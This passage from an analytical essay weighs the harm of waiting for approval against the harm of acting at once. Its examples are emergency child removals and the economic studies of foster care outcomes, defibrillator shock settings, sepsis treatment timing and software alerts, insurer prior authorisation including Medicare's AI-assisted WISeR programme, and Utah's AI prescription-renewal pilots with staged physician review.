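Other federal appeals courts had described the emergency exception differently. In *Good v. Dauphin County* (1989), the Third Circuit asked whether officials had reason to believe that "life or limb is in immediate jeopardy". The Seventh Circuit required probable cause for a removal in *Donald v. Polk County* (1988). But in *Lossman v. Pekarske* (1983), which Jacobs quoted with approval, it had said that a threat to a child's safety was reason enough to act before holding a hearing. The Seventh Circuit also allowed caseworkers to inspect a child's body for marks without probable cause if they followed fairly strict state regulations.

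New York's statute already allowed emergency removals only when there was not enough time to apply for a court order. So the majority's rule, though much stricter than the city's practice, added little to what state law required of caseworkers. The main change was that families could now enforce the time requirement as a constitutional right.

In England, section 46 of the Children Act 1989 allows a police officer to take a child to a safe place without a court order if the officer has reasonable cause to believe that the child would otherwise be likely to suffer significant harm. The police may keep the child for no more than 72 hours, after which the local authority normally needs a court order or the parents' agreement to keep the child away from home. This limit reduces the harm a mistaken removal can do, but even three days away can harm a young child.

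In Sweden, local committees usually remove the child before a court rules in contested cases. Helénsdotter (2025), in *Surviving Childhood*, explains that a committee must petition a court if the parents or the child refuse consent. In 80% of these cases, the committee takes the child into emergency care and then has a week to tell the court. Judges ended emergency care before ruling on the petition in only 0.6% of her main sample, usually because the committee had made an administrative error.

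That figure leaves out petitions the committees withdrew, so it understates how often they changed their minds, but it is still very low. Perhaps the committees are nearly always right about emergencies, but judges may also be reluctant to move a child twice in a few weeks. If they are, a judge who reviews a removal afterward will catch fewer mistakes than the same judge would have caught beforehand.

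### Learning from strict and lenient investigators

Court judgments and statutes don't show whether removal makes children better or worse off. Simply comparing removed children with those who stay at home is misleading, because investigators tend to remove children from the most troubled families. These children might have done badly wherever they lived. Removing children at random would be unethical, so economists have looked for cases where chance already affects the decision.

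In many child protection offices, each new report goes to the next investigator on a list. Some investigators recommend removal more readily than others, so a family's place in the queue partly determines whether its child is removed. Suppose a lenient and a strict investigator handle 1,000 similar cases each, and the lenient one removes 30 children while the strict one removes 50. Years later, the police have arrested 120 children from the first group and 116 from the second. If the groups differ only in the 20 extra removals, those removals led to four fewer children being arrested, so removal reduced the chance of arrest by 4/20, or 20 percentage points, for the children whom only the strict investigator would remove.

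In general, the estimated effect is

(*Y*s − *Y*l)/(*R*s − *R*l),

where *Y* is the average outcome, *R* is the share of children removed, and the subscripts stand for the strict and lenient investigators. Because the bottom of the fraction is small, a little random variation in the outcomes can change the estimate a great deal. The studies therefore need many thousands of cases, and their results are often imprecise even then.

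The method also assumes that cases go to investigators by chance, that investigators affect the children's later lives only through the removal decision, and that a strict investigator would generally remove any child a lenient one would. The first assumption is fairly easy to check, since strict and lenient investigators should then have similar kinds of cases. The second is harder to check, because an investigator who removes many children may also refer many parents for drug treatment.

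### Illinois and Michigan

*Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (Doyle, 2007) used this method to study school-age children in Illinois whose families were already receiving public health insurance. Doyle concluded that children in marginal cases tended to do better at home. Among 15,039 children in the Chicago area, removal raised the chance of appearing in juvenile court by an estimated 35 percentage points (the average for the whole group was 17%). An ordinary comparison of removed children with the others found almost no difference.

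His estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true increase could plausibly be between about 8 and 62 points. He also estimated a 29-point increase for teenage births, but the standard error was 17 points, so that result could be due to chance. Doyle urged caution about such large and uncertain figures. He was more confident that removal was unlikely to bring large benefits for these children. In a later paper, *Causal Effects of Foster Care*, Doyle (2011) also reported more emergency healthcare episodes among children who entered foster care.

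*Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (Gross and Baron, 2021) applied the same method in Michigan and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It covered 242,233 investigations of schoolchildren between 2008 and 2016. In marginal cases, removal cut the chance that someone would later report the child as a victim of abuse or neglect by 13.2 percentage points, from 25.5%. The chance of a confirmed report fell by 5.3 points, or more than half. Removed children also attended about ten more days of school a year, and their maths scores rose by 0.36 standard deviations. Their reading scores and juvenile court records also seemed to improve, but those estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance.

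Gross and Baron found no clear difference in the first year after removal between children who had entered foster care and similar children who had stayed at home. The benefits appeared three to five years after removal, when most of the children were living with their birth parents again. The most likely explanation is that many parents had improved. While their children are away, parents in Michigan receive free services such as drug treatment and parenting classes, and a judge must agree that the home is safe before the children return. Adults who had lost a child to foster care were also less likely to mistreat children years later.

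*Is There a Foster Care-to-Prison Pipeline?* (Baron and Gross, 2022), by the same two economists, found that removal reduced the chance of an arrest by age 19 by 25 percentage points, from a baseline of 37%, again in marginal cases. The estimated reduction was larger for children whose cases probably involved more serious mistreatment. Where the mistreatment was probably milder, the reduction was smaller and could have been due to chance.

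### Rhode Island and Sweden

According to Baron and Gross, a study of young children in Rhode Island by Bald, Chyn, Hastings and Machelett found that removal led to large educational gains for girls under six and had no effects for the other groups. Gross and Baron argue that this study is seriously flawed because it covers only cases in which the investigator confirmed the allegation. The same investigator decides whether to confirm an allegation and whether to recommend removal. An investigator who recommends removal often may also confirm many weak allegations, so her confirmed cases would not resemble those of a more lenient colleague. When Gross and Baron restricted their own Michigan data in the same way, the estimated benefits became much smaller. The Rhode Island findings may therefore be due more to how the sample was selected than to the effects of removal.

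The most alarming results come from Sweden, where Helénsdotter compared strict and lenient judges using 21,597 court files from 2001 to 2019. In marginal cases, removal made a child 6.8 percentage points more likely to die by the year they turned 19. The death rate among similar children whom the court did not remove was 1.8%. Most of the additional deaths were suicides by children still in care. Among children old enough to harm themselves, the rise in suicides was already clear nine months after the judgment.

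She also read case notes and official investigations into deaths from unnatural causes. Failures of care, such as long interruptions in psychiatric treatment and poor supervision, contributed to more than half of these deaths. Violence or harmful influence from other young people in care contributed to a fifth. The hospital data fit this explanation, since removed children had fewer planned appointments and more hospital admissions for mental illness in the months before the suicides rose.

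If the estimate is right, there was one additional death for roughly every 15 marginal removals. Such a large effect needs to be confirmed in other countries before anyone relies on its exact size. The estimate also comes from an unusual group, since only about 30% of children in Swedish care are there without consent, and around half of the children in the study had engaged in crime, drug use or other destructive behaviour. Many were probably teenagers in trouble rather than small children whose parents had hit them.

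Many of the children who "stayed at home" had already spent time in emergency care and returned, because committees had removed most of the children in the study before the judge ruled. For them, the study compares a long stay in care with a short one. It therefore suggests that judges should look hard at whether to keep a child in care, but it provides less evidence on whether the first emergency removal was a mistake.

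### Why the results differ

Chance probably does not explain why the Illinois and Michigan results conflict. Gross and Baron can reject, at the 1% level, a rise in juvenile delinquency in Michigan as large as the one Doyle estimated for Illinois. They can also reject a fall in maths scores equivalent to the drop in adult earnings he estimated, about $1,300 a quarter. That drop is larger than the $1,044 that the young adults in his sample earned on average. The true effects in Illinois may well have been smaller than his estimates, but the two states still seem to differ.

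The most likely reason is what happened to children after removal. In the late 1990s, children stayed in foster care longer in Illinois than in any other state with figures, and 45% lived in three or more homes. In the Michigan study, the typical stay was more than two years shorter, and 31% lived in three or more homes. Federal law had also changed during the Illinois study to encourage shorter stays. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they cannot prove which feature helped or harmed the children, but moving a frightened child from home to home probably makes a difference.

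The quality of care also differed between Michigan and Sweden. In national data, only 0.71% of children in Michigan foster care were recorded as mistreated, though official figures probably miss some cases. Swedish government agencies had repeatedly found severe and widespread failings in the country's foster care.

The studies also covered different children. The Swedish judges saw only children for whom a committee had already sought a court order, while the American investigators saw every child a neighbour or teacher had reported. The Michigan study left out reports of sexual abuse because those went to more experienced investigators, and Doyle excluded them for much the same reason. So none of the American results applies directly to a child in Sarah Tenenbaum's position.

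Helénsdotter suggests that the American method may cause some of the disagreement. Investigators can influence a family in ways other than removal, whereas a Swedish judge makes a single decision and may meet the family once or not at all. The concern is reasonable, but Gross and Baron tested it by estimating the effects of family services separately. Services without removal made little difference, and the estimated benefits of removal stayed about the same size but became less precise.

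The harm of a needless removal depends on the foster care system, so an agency cannot take a single value from this research and use it everywhere. The harm may be fairly small in a system that finds a child one stable home and helps the parents, but removal can itself be fatal in one that interrupts psychiatric treatment and houses vulnerable teenagers together. A required second opinion could therefore be valuable in the second system and harmful in the first, even if it stopped the same kinds of removal. Bald, Gross and Doyle, who between them worked on several of the conflicting studies, later wrote a review together that identified where foster care policy most needs better evidence.

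### Clear emergencies

All these estimates concern marginal cases, meaning children whom a strict investigator would remove and a lenient one would leave at home. Doyle explains why with a diagram that ranks children by the severity of their abuse. Both investigators would leave children at the low end at home and remove those at the high end. The method can't measure the effect of removal on either group, because the decision is the same whichever investigator the family gets.

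Every investigator would remove the children in the most obvious danger. Even if the Illinois results are exactly right, they are no reason to leave a child with a parent who has just broken the child's arm. The benefits in Michigan would not justify removing children whom every investigator considers safe.

Judges refuse removal mainly in marginal cases, so the studies are good evidence about whether those refusals help or harm children. But the studies cannot measure the harm from delay in clear cases, where delay is most dangerous.

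### Counting the mistakes

Deaths of children whom an agency already knew about are the most visible sign of errors of waiting. Doyle reports that, at the time of his study, federal figures attributed about 1,400 child deaths a year in the United States to abuse, while agencies investigated more than two million children. Even if every child who died had been under investigation that year, that would be fewer than one death for every 1,400 children investigated. An agency would have to remove an enormous number of children to prevent most of those deaths by removing more at random, so it needs some way to recognise the most dangerous homes.

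A child's death after an earlier report does not always mean that officials were wrong to wait. They may have had no more reason to remove that child than hundreds of others who came to no harm. To tell whether waiting was a mistake, an inquiry has to reconstruct what the officials knew at the time and examine how they treated similar families. In some cases the findings will be damning, for example when a file contains several hospital reports of unexplained injuries.

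Comparing the death rates of different groups does not show the effect of removal, because abused children and children placed in care both came from more troubled homes to begin with. Doyle cites research in which abused children were three times as likely as others to die in childhood. Helénsdotter cites studies in which children who had been in care were three to five times as likely as their peers to die in adolescence or early adulthood. Someone could use the first figure to argue for more removals and the second to argue for fewer.

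When an agency removes a child as an emergency and sends her home within thirty days, the short stay suggests that the removal may have been a mistake, but doesn't prove it. Sarah Tenenbaum was away for less than nine hours, and the agency found nothing to support its suspicions. But a child may also go home quickly because the violent adult has moved out or a grandmother has moved in. In that case, the removal may have protected her at the only time she needed it.

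A long stay does not prove that the removal was right, either. Foster children in Illinois spent four years in care on average, and those whose removal was a borderline decision seem to have been worse off for it. Counts of short stays can therefore help reviewers choose which files to examine, but someone still has to read them to find out what changed between the removal and the return.

### After a publicised death

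Critics of child protection agencies often claim that removals rise after newspapers report the death of a child whom officials had failed to protect. The best-known example is from England, where a court convicted three people in November 2008 over the death of Peter Connelly, a London toddler whom social workers, doctors and police had seen many times. Local authorities' applications for care orders rose sharply in the following months.

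The timing makes it likely that the publicity contributed, but some of the increase may have been a recovery. Applications had fallen earlier that year, after the government introduced much higher court fees and a new procedure for care cases. An application for a care order is also different from an emergency removal. Even if the publicity caused the whole increase, local authorities might have been correcting a habit of waiting too long.

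A single death is weak evidence that an agency's threshold for removing children is wrong. If an agency leaves 10,000 children at home each year, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed that year, the chance of at least one death is about 63%, even if every decision was reasonable. An agency that became stricter after every death would keep tightening its rules without learning anything new about its decisions. Harm from removal attracts less attention, because a suicide in a group home months after a needless removal seldom leads anyone to question the removal decision.

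Removal rates can change for reasons other than the danger to individual children. Doyle notes that the number of American children in foster care rose from 100,000 to 600,000 during the 1960s, fell to 200,000 by the end of the 1970s and passed 500,000 by the end of the 1980s. He links these changes to a shifting emphasis between protecting children and keeping families together.

If investigators become stricter after a publicised death, most of the additional children they remove will come from marginal cases, which the economists' method was designed to study. The results from Illinois and Sweden suggest that many of these children would be worse off. The Michigan results are more encouraging, but Baron and Gross found the clearest benefits where mistreatment was probably more serious. They found no clear reduction in crime among the milder cases, which are the ones a frightened agency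 is likely to add.

### A delay of hours or days

These studies compare children who spent months or years in care with children who did not. None of them measures the effect of delaying a removal by a day, so a finding that removal helps does not mean that a short wait for approval does serious harm. In Michigan, half of all removals happened more than ten days after the investigation began. In many of those cases there was probably time to consult a judge, although some of the children may have become unsafe only shortly before they were removed.

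The lack of a clear difference in Michigan during the first year suggests that a day's wait does little harm in marginal cases. This isn't proof, because school attendance and abuse reports could look the same in both groups even if a few children left at home suffered terrible injuries. Gross and Baron also suggest that the threat of removal may have restrained some parents in the short run, which would have made staying at home look safer than it usually is.

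To measure the harm caused by delay, researchers would need to compare similar children whose cases took different lengths of time to approve. They might compare courts where a judge is available quickly with courts where one is not, or reports that arrive on a Friday afternoon with those that arrive on a Monday morning. They would have to include the clear cases and record the day of each injury. They would also need to check that Friday reports are not more serious than Monday ones, since a teacher who fears for a child may be most anxious to report before the weekend.

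## Delay in urgent medical treatment

Hospitals record the time of almost everything they do, so medical researchers can study delay more closely than child protection researchers can. The time available for a decision also varies more in medicine. A patient whose heart has stopped pumping needs help within minutes and one with a severe infection within hours, but one running low on blood pressure tablets may have weeks to get more.

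### Implanted defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator sits under a patient's skin, monitors the heartbeat and gives an electric shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. The most dangerous is ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. The patient passes out within seconds and usually dies within minutes unless the heart returns to a normal rhythm. No doctor could read the recording and approve a shock in time, so the device gives the shock without waiting for approval.

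People approve an implantable defibrillator's shocks as a class, months or years in advance, and review each shock afterward. A cardiologist recommends the device and the patient agrees to it. The cardiologist then sets how fast the heart must beat, and for how long, before the device acts. After a shock, she can look at what the device recorded and change the settings.

An implantable defibrillator sometimes shocks a patient who does not need it, in response to a fast but less dangerous heart rhythm or electrical noise from a broken wire. According to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, the rate of these inappropriate shocks was as high as 13% to 17% at the time of the early trials. A later analysis of 16 trials put it at 6.4% a year, and one study of devices with better detection software found 1.9% a year. Newer designs that keep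 the wires out of the heart have a higher rate. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* reports inappropriate shocks in 7.1% of patients within a year.

Children have more of these shocks, partly because their hearts beat fast during exercise. In *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, 22% of patients had at least one. The shocks quickly became less frequent after doctors raised the heart rate that triggers them and set the device to monitor the rhythm for longer before firing. The devices still detected the life-threatening rhythms.

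A needless shock is painful and frightening, and it may be dangerous. In one early trial, patients who had an inappropriate shock were twice as likely to die as those who had not. But *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* also cites research in which repeated shocks triggered by an irregular heartbeat were linked to a worse outlook, while shocks caused by a faulty wire were not. This suggests that much of the extra risk comes from the heart disease that set off the shock.

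*Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy* reports that one patient in eight had a warranted shock over about four years, roughly five times the rate of inappropriate shocks. That ratio slightly overstates the defibrillator's benefit, since some of the rhythms it correctly identifies would have stopped without treatment.

The MADIT-RIT trial tested how quickly an implanted defibrillator should treat a fast heart rate. According to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*, it randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three groups. In the first, the device had the usual settings and treated rates of 170 beats a minute or more within 2.5 seconds. In the second, it treated only rates of 200 or more, after 2.5 seconds. In the third, it waited 60 seconds before treating a rate of 170 to 199, and 12 seconds before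 treating a rate of 200 to 249.

Moss and colleagues reported in 2012 that both new settings in their trial cut the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by more than three-quarters. Deaths fell by about 55% in the group whose devices ignored slower rhythms and by about 44% in the group with longer waits, though the second result could have been due to chance. The usual settings had evidently triggered treatment too readily. Waiting helped because many fast rhythms end by themselves within a minute, and the device could use that time to detect whether they had.

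Approving a class of actions in advance works unusually well for defibrillators. The device can measure most of what determines whether a shock is needed, the same patient bears the harm of a needless shock or a missed one, and every shock leaves a recording that a doctor can check. A child protection agency has none of these advantages when it decides whether to remove a child.

### How much an hour matters in sepsis

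Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, the most dangerous form, blood pressure falls so low that the organs do not get enough blood. Patients need antibiotics quickly, but researchers disagree about how much harm each hour of delay does.

The best-known estimate comes from New York State, which in 2013 required every hospital to adopt a protocol for sepsis. Within three hours, staff had to take blood cultures, measure lactate (a sign of poor circulation) and give antibiotics. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour et al., 2017) studied 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death rose by 4% with each extra hour a hospital took to finish these steps. The increase was the same for each hour's delay in giving antibiotics.

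A 4% rise in the odds of death is smaller than a rise of 4 percentage points in the risk. For patients with a 20% chance of dying, an hour's delay raises that chance to about 20.6%, which would mean about six more deaths among 1,000 such patients.

Other estimates vary widely. *Systematic Review on the Effects of Prompt Antibiotic Treatment on Survival* cites a 2006 study by Kumar and colleagues that estimated that mortality rose 7.6% for every hour septic shock went untreated. Some later studies also found that delay raised mortality, while others found no link.

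Studies of treatment delay are hard to interpret because doctors treat the sickest patients first, which can make early treatment look harmful. *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments, time to treatment* followed 1,559 patients in Norway. Of those who received antibiotics within an hour, 13.6% died within 30 days, compared with 5.9% of those who received them after two to three hours.

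Such a pattern can arise when doctors treat the sickest patients first. Suppose 30% of 100 very ill patients and 5% of 100 mildly ill patients will die no matter when they get antibiotics. Doctors treat 80 of the very ill patients and 20 of the mildly ill within an hour, and the rest later. Then 25 of the 100 patients treated early will die, but only 10 of the 100 treated later. Prompt treatment seems to more than double the death rate, although the timing made no difference.

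Researchers can adjust for blood pressure, age and other recorded signs of illness, as Seymour and colleagues did, but doctors at the bedside notice things that go unrecorded. The bias can also make delay look worse than it is. Patients with vague symptoms tend to wait longer and may be harder to treat for other reasons, and a hospital that is slow to give antibiotics may also be slow to give other care.

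A randomised trial avoids these problems. *Prehospital antibiotics in the ambulance for sepsis* (Alam and colleagues, 2018) reported on almost 2,700 Dutch patients, some of whom received antibiotics in the ambulance, about 96 minutes earlier than the rest. In both groups, 8% died within 28 days.

This result is compatible with the estimate by Seymour and colleagues. If their estimate is right, treating these patients 96 minutes earlier should have cut the death rate by less than half a percentage point, and a trial of this size could easily miss a difference four times as large. Few of the Dutch patients had septic shock, in which delay is probably most dangerous. Still, the trial makes it unlikely that a delay of an hour or two matters a great deal for the average patient with suspected sepsis.

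Acting too readily also does harm. Antibiotics can cause allergic reactions, kidney damage and severe bowel infections. *Association of Adverse Events With Antibiotic Use in Hospitalized Patients* (Tamma et al., 2017) found that 20% of 1,488 hospital patients who took antibiotics had at least one side effect from them. Overuse also breeds resistant bacteria, which can infect people who had no part in the decision.

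### Sepsis alerts and the doctor's confirmation

Hospitals increasingly use software to find patients who may have sepsis. Johns Hopkins researchers developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which reads patients' records continuously and alerts staff when it detects signs of sepsis. A clinician then opens a page in the record and confirms or dismisses the alert. The software does not order treatment.

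Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS across more than 590,000 patient encounters. They compared patients whose clinicians acted on an alert within three hours with patients whose clinicians did not. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group. Because all the patients in the comparison had alerts, this difference does not measure the benefit of having the software.

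Earlier antibiotics probably explain only part of the difference. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* puts the time saved at 1.85 hours. If about 18% of patients would otherwise die, the New York estimate implies that giving antibiotics that much sooner would lower mortality by about one percentage point. The other two points may reflect closer overall attention, or differences between patients that the researchers could not measure. For example, staff may respond fastest on well-run wards, where patients do better anyway.

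The confirmation step filtered out many patients. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 alerts from the same system. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them, but only 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

Suppose the software had ordered antibiotics for 1,000 such alerts without waiting. About 380 of the patients would have sepsis. If 20% of them would otherwise die, the New York estimate implies that avoiding an hour's wait would save two or three lives, and avoiding a ten-minute wait would save fewer than one. Up to 620 other patients would receive antibiotics for sepsis they did not have, though some might need them for a milder infection. If 20% of the 620 had side effects, that would be about 124 people, most of whom would recover.

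The software would therefore cause about 50 cases of side effects for each life it saved by avoiding an hour's wait, and about 300 for each life saved by avoiding a ten-minute wait. A hospital might reasonably accept the first trade-off and reject the second. These figures probably overstate the harm from acting at once, because the first dose can serve as a holding measure, and a doctor who then rules out sepsis can stop the drug. A less accurate system would cause many more side effects for each life saved. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, independent researchers found that only 12% of alerts from the widely used Epic Sepsis Model were correct, and that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

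Recent evidence on sepsis alerts is encouraging but limited. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts. Hospitals that install alerts often train their staff at the same time, so the software may not account for all of the reduction.

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts measured what happened in real care. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% in the other group. Because the trial was randomised, the alerts probably caused the improvement, but how much patients benefited depends on how much the time saved matters.

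None of these studies compared treating patients on the software's alert alone with treating them after a clinician confirmed it, so they don't show whether the confirmation step does more good than harm. A hospital could more easily investigate why so many alerts go unanswered for over an hour, which would also be useful.

### Asking the insurer first

American health insurers often require a doctor to get their agreement, called prior authorisation, before they will pay for a treatment. This differs from the other approval rules here because a doctor has already judged the treatment appropriate, and the insurer is deciding whether to pay. But few patients can afford treatment without the insurer's agreement, so prior authorisation is good evidence of what happens when treatment has to wait for approval.

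In a December 2024 American Medical Association survey of 1,000 practising physicians, 93% said that prior authorisation delayed care, and 29% said that it had led to a serious adverse event for a patient in their care.

The second figure is alarming. It shows that harmful delays occur but gives little idea of how often. It is the share of doctors who remember such an event rather than the share of patients who suffer one, and a doctor who answers yes may be thinking of one patient in a career or ten in the past year. The doctors also decided for themselves whether the delay caused the harm. The association represents doctors, who dislike the paperwork, and it campaigns for limits on prior authorisation.

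Insurance records provide harder evidence about patients' health. *Effect of Access to Prescribed PCSK9 Inhibitors on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (Myers et al., 2019) studied people whose doctors had prescribed a powerful cholesterol drug. The rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events was about 10% higher among those whose insurer refused to pay than among those whose insurer paid. Insurers do not refuse at random, so some of this gap may reflect other differences between the two groups.

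*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (2023), by Brot-Goldberg and colleagues, has a stronger design. Medicare, the federal programme for people aged 65 and over or with disabilities, assigns many low-income members to a drug plan at random, and only some plans require prior authorisation for a given drug. The requirement cut use of a restricted drug by about 27%. Roughly half of the patients it deterred took a related drug instead, and the other half took nothing. The restrictions saved about $96 per person a year and cost about $10 in paperwork.

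The economists concluded that the savings probably exceeded the value of the drugs to the patients who went without them. They inferred that value from people's choices, which may be a poor guide when patients do not understand what a drug does for them. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that prior authorisation only delays care.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026, when it launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in six states. Private companies use AI to help check requests for treatments such as steroid injections into the spine, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The programme excludes emergencies and treatments that would be substantially risky to delay, according to the Financial Express article *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Only a licensed clinician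 may recommend that Medicare refuse to pay.

The programme has a good reason to exist. Medicare spent $10.3 billion on skin substitutes in 2024, and the average cost per service had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years. WISeR also covers arthroscopic surgery for arthritic knees. In a 2002 trial by Moseley and colleagues, patients who had that operation did no better than patients who had a sham one. Delaying an operation that does not work harms nobody, and refusing it spares the patient the risks of surgery.

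HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after WISeR's launch. In the first six months, use of spinal injections fell by 15.0% and use of the programme's other services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that use of services outside the programme did not change significantly, which makes it likely that WISeR caused the fall. Neprash said that they could not yet tell whether the care patients did not receive was wasteful or necessary.

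Some of the missing injections may only have been late. If every injection were delayed by two weeks, clinics would give about 8% fewer in the first six months, even if the companies approved every request. Repeated treatments would fall further, because a patient who is due an injection every 13 weeks but waits two extra weeks each time gets 13% fewer. Not every patient waits that long, so delay is unlikely to explain the whole fall, but a longer follow-up would help separate late care from care that never happened.

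Reports of long waits are common. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours each way for his quarterly injection. In February he arrived to find that he needed approval, went home without the injection, and made the trip again about a month later. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the programme, relays an Ohio urology executive's estimate that requests took two weeks, although the programme allows 72 hours. It also reports that companies in Texas approved 62% of requests at the first attempt. Missing paperwork may account for many of the rest, so this figure does not measure how much care was unnecessary.

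Medicare has acknowledged some of the problems. Within three months of the launch, according to TechTarget, it had sent letters asking at least four of the six companies for explanations or correction plans, citing slow responses and technical faults. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that Medicare later ordered the company in Washington State to correct its missed deadlines.

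The companies also have a financial interest in refusing treatments. The Spokesman-Review's *Pilot program aims to cut waste in Medicare with AI* reports that part of their pay depends on how much money they save Medicare. A reviewer who earns more by refusing is likely to refuse warranted treatments more often, even if she also stops more of the wasteful ones.

Doctors can avoid the wait by treating first and letting the company review the claim before Medicare pays. In theory that is retrospective review, but a clinic that gives a $20,000 treatment and then loses the review may never get the money back, so most will probably request approval before treating.

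Medicare's exclusions show that its officials considered irreversible harm, but they seem to have treated pain as something that can wait. Fu (2026), in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, quotes a Washington doctor whose patients have several episodes of incontinence a day and who says that appealing a refusal can take weeks. A patient who wins her appeal gets the treatment, but nothing makes up for the weeks without it. The companies would need to stop a good deal of waste to justify that loss for treatments that usually work, though they may well be stopping that much waste in skin substitutes.

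### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions. The state based its case for the pilot on the harm caused by delay. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes failure to take medication as one of the largest causes of avoidable illness and spending, and puts renewals at roughly 80% of all medication activity.

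In MS NOW's *Letting AI process refills is the wrong solution to a pressing problem*, an emergency physician who opposes the pilot describes a woman in her sixties who came to the hospital at 11 p.m. because she had run out of blood pressure tablets days earlier. She could not see her own doctor for weeks, and nobody would approve the prescription over the phone. She waited four hours for a drug she had taken successfully for five years.

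The pilot has several safeguards. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* lists 190 permitted medicines, which exclude painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. The system cannot start a new prescription or change a treatment plan, and it passes doubtful cases to a doctor. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how the company's doctors are supposed to withdraw in stages. In each group of medicines, they review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 after they are sent. The system then works alone unless its rules require a clinician.

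Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April, complaining that nobody had consulted it. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state refused, mainly because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. The results so far therefore come mainly from a system that requires prior approval, although early headlines described AI prescribing by itself.

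TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It sent the other 28% to a doctor, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them. Out of 100 requests, the system would have renewed six or seven that a doctor wanted to know more about, and held back about nine that a doctor thought it could have renewed.

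Renewing a prescription without all the information one would want, such as a recent blood test, is not always a mistake. A patient who stops taking her tablets while she waits for a test may be worse off than one who takes them for another month. The sensible answer will often be a 30-day renewal and an appointment for the test, which the pilot's rules already allow as a holding measure.

Later figures are less reassuring. According to records that journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic relayed, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and in all 13 cases both doctors disagreed with the AI. Doctronic says it has had no adverse events. Its own doctors did the early reviews, and the state has since asked ten volunteer clinicians to check the data.

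Finding no serious mistakes in the first 250 renewals would still leave considerable doubt about the system's safety. A system that makes a serious mistake in 1.2% of renewals has about a 5% chance of making none in the first 250. After another 1,000 renewals without one, the same 5% chance would correspond to an error rate of about 0.24%. Doctors reviewing the renewals can also miss errors caused by missing information. *Nonalgorithmic* cites a *JAMA Internal Medicine* commentary noting that public documents do not show whether the system has access to laboratory results, although some of the permitted drugs require regular blood tests.

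The argument from delay is weaker here than in sepsis because the decision can wait longer and patients know the deadline in advance. A patient can count her tablets and ask for more a week before they run out. If she forgets, many American states let a pharmacist give her a few days' supply. The woman in the emergency department suffered because she could not reach anyone authorized to approve her prescription, and a doctor who answered within a day would have helped her as much as a system that answered within a minute.

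That is roughly the service Doctronic offered while its doctors reviewed every request. If they usually replied within hours, patients gained most of the speed without giving up prior approval. The state could check this by publishing the approval times. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, after about three months, the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The most useful measure would be how many days patients go without their medicine, compared with similar patients who renew in the usual way.

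Cost is a better argument for removing the doctor. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, which would pay for two minutes of a doctor's time at a hypothetical $120 an hour. If careful review takes ten minutes, the company must charge more, lose money or rush the review. If it charges more, some patients might go without their medicine. That would also be an error of waiting, but a public subsidy for the review would prevent it without removing the doctor.

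Utah approved more pilots in October. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one from August AI, which will also renew existing prescriptions. At first, doctors will check each renewal before it goes out; in later phases, they will check only afterwards. Another pilot, from Nolla Health, writes new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. For the next 400 patients, a doctor reviews prescriptions weekly, after they go out. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

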